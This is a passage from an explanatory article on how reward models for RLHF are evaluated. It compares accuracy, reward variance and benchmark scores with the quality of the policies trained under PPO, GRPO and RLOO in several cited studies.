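|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama, 3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma, 2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Tulu, 8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
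| RM-Gemma, 2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The 8B reward model was the best choice for one policy and the worst for another. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the gold reward.

Under GRPO, the 8B model's lead with Llama 3.2 1B disappeared, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. This is expected if the lead came from reward variance, which GRPO's standardization largely removes. No experiment here used PPO. The argument about unequal prompts also applies to PPO, but the size of the effect could differ.

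### Mistakes that help

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, shows that some mistakes do no harm and others speed up learning.

Suppose the best answer has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad answers, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. By the gradient formula above, the best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer, and the best answer's probability initially falls. Once the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer, the reward variance is tiny and further progress is very slow.

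If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the initial policy produces the best answer rarely enough.

They used this analysis to design a more forgiving measure of accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward, because the policy is unlikely to move towards them. They then trained four policies of 1B to 3B parameters with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so the analysis is not yet enough to pick a good reward model in practice.

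### Raw training reward is not comparable

If accuracy is an imperfect guide, a developer might try to judge reward models by how high the reward climbs during training. This works even less well. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained Alpaca 7B with PPO against four public reward models of about 7B parameters, using the same hyperparameters each time. They measured accuracy on a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data that they had cleaned with GPT-4. Human judges compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

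| Reward model | Accuracy | Human judges: win / tie / lose | GPT-4: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 |

The Starling reward model gave the lowest average reward during training but produced the best policy, while the Beaver reward model gave the highest and produced the worst. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reward models' inaccuracy explains this mismatch, but differences between the models' arbitrary zero points would be enough to explain it.

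Apart from the reward curves, the results support the usual view that better reward models train better policies. The reward models' ranking by accuracy matches the human judges' ranking of the policies trained with them, except that the top two policies have the same number of wins. A 34B version of Starling also ranked the policies in the same order overall. But on questions that tested only helpfulness, it scored the policy trained with Pythia above the one trained with Starling-7B, even though Starling-7B was 8 points more accurate on those questions. If the 34B model scores responses somewhat like Starling-7B does, this exception is more convincing, because the similarity would favor the policy trained with Starling-7B.

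The comparison has its own confounds. The reward models came from different developers and had different training data. Liu and colleagues also kept the hyperparameters fixed, so any KL penalty would have been stricter for reward models with smaller reward scales.

### How well benchmarks predict PPO results

The reward model accuracies in *Elephant in the Room* range from below chance to 78%, a range wide enough that accuracy should predict policy quality to some extent. *RewardBench 2* runs PPO with reward models whose accuracies span a narrower range. The table lists seven of its 17 reward models. The two result columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

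| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a different network than the policy | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same lineage as the policy, highest score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same lineage, best PPO result | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same lineage, lowest score among decent models | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Deliberately bad | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Deliberately bad | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
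| Deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The researchers trained some reward models on reversed preferences to make them very bad, and the worst of these severely damaged the policy, which had a starting score of 54.1. Across the 12 reward models that matched the policy and its training prompts, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.9 between benchmark scores and policy scores after PPO. Without the three bad models, the correlation is about −0.3, and the remaining nine policies score within 1.2 points of each other. An accuracy benchmark can therefore rule out a bad reward model, but it can't rank good ones.

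This helps explain why studies disagree. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results, but only among top reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, the new benchmark's ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the PPO ranking, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, where a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

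Best-of-n can also miss problems that appear in PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), reward models trained in three ways from the same 3B network did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them led to rapid overoptimization when used to train a 1B policy with PPO.

A larger reward model can fail in this way too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning, the 14B model Qwen3-14B and the 32B model RRM-32B. Their accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The paper then used each judge to train an 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with the 14B judge kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with the 32B judge collapsed.

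Lai and colleagues then checked the judges' reasoning. When RRM-32B chose the right answer on HelpSteer3, its stated reasons disagreed with a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the 14B judge. For example, a judge might choose a comforting reply because it uses bullet points. The verdict is right for that pair, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of writing comforting replies.

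The paper proposes a stricter score that counts a verdict only if the reasoning is also sound. This score had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' average performance, compared with 0.37 for plain accuracy on the same benchmark. Most of that difference comes from the collapsed run, which used RRM-32B. When recalculated from the published scores of the other six judges, the correlations are 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for plain accuracy. Plain accuracy therefore predicted policy performance fairly well among those six, all built on Qwen3, but did not predict RRM-32B's failure. A weakness of the stricter score is that the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons agreed with them.
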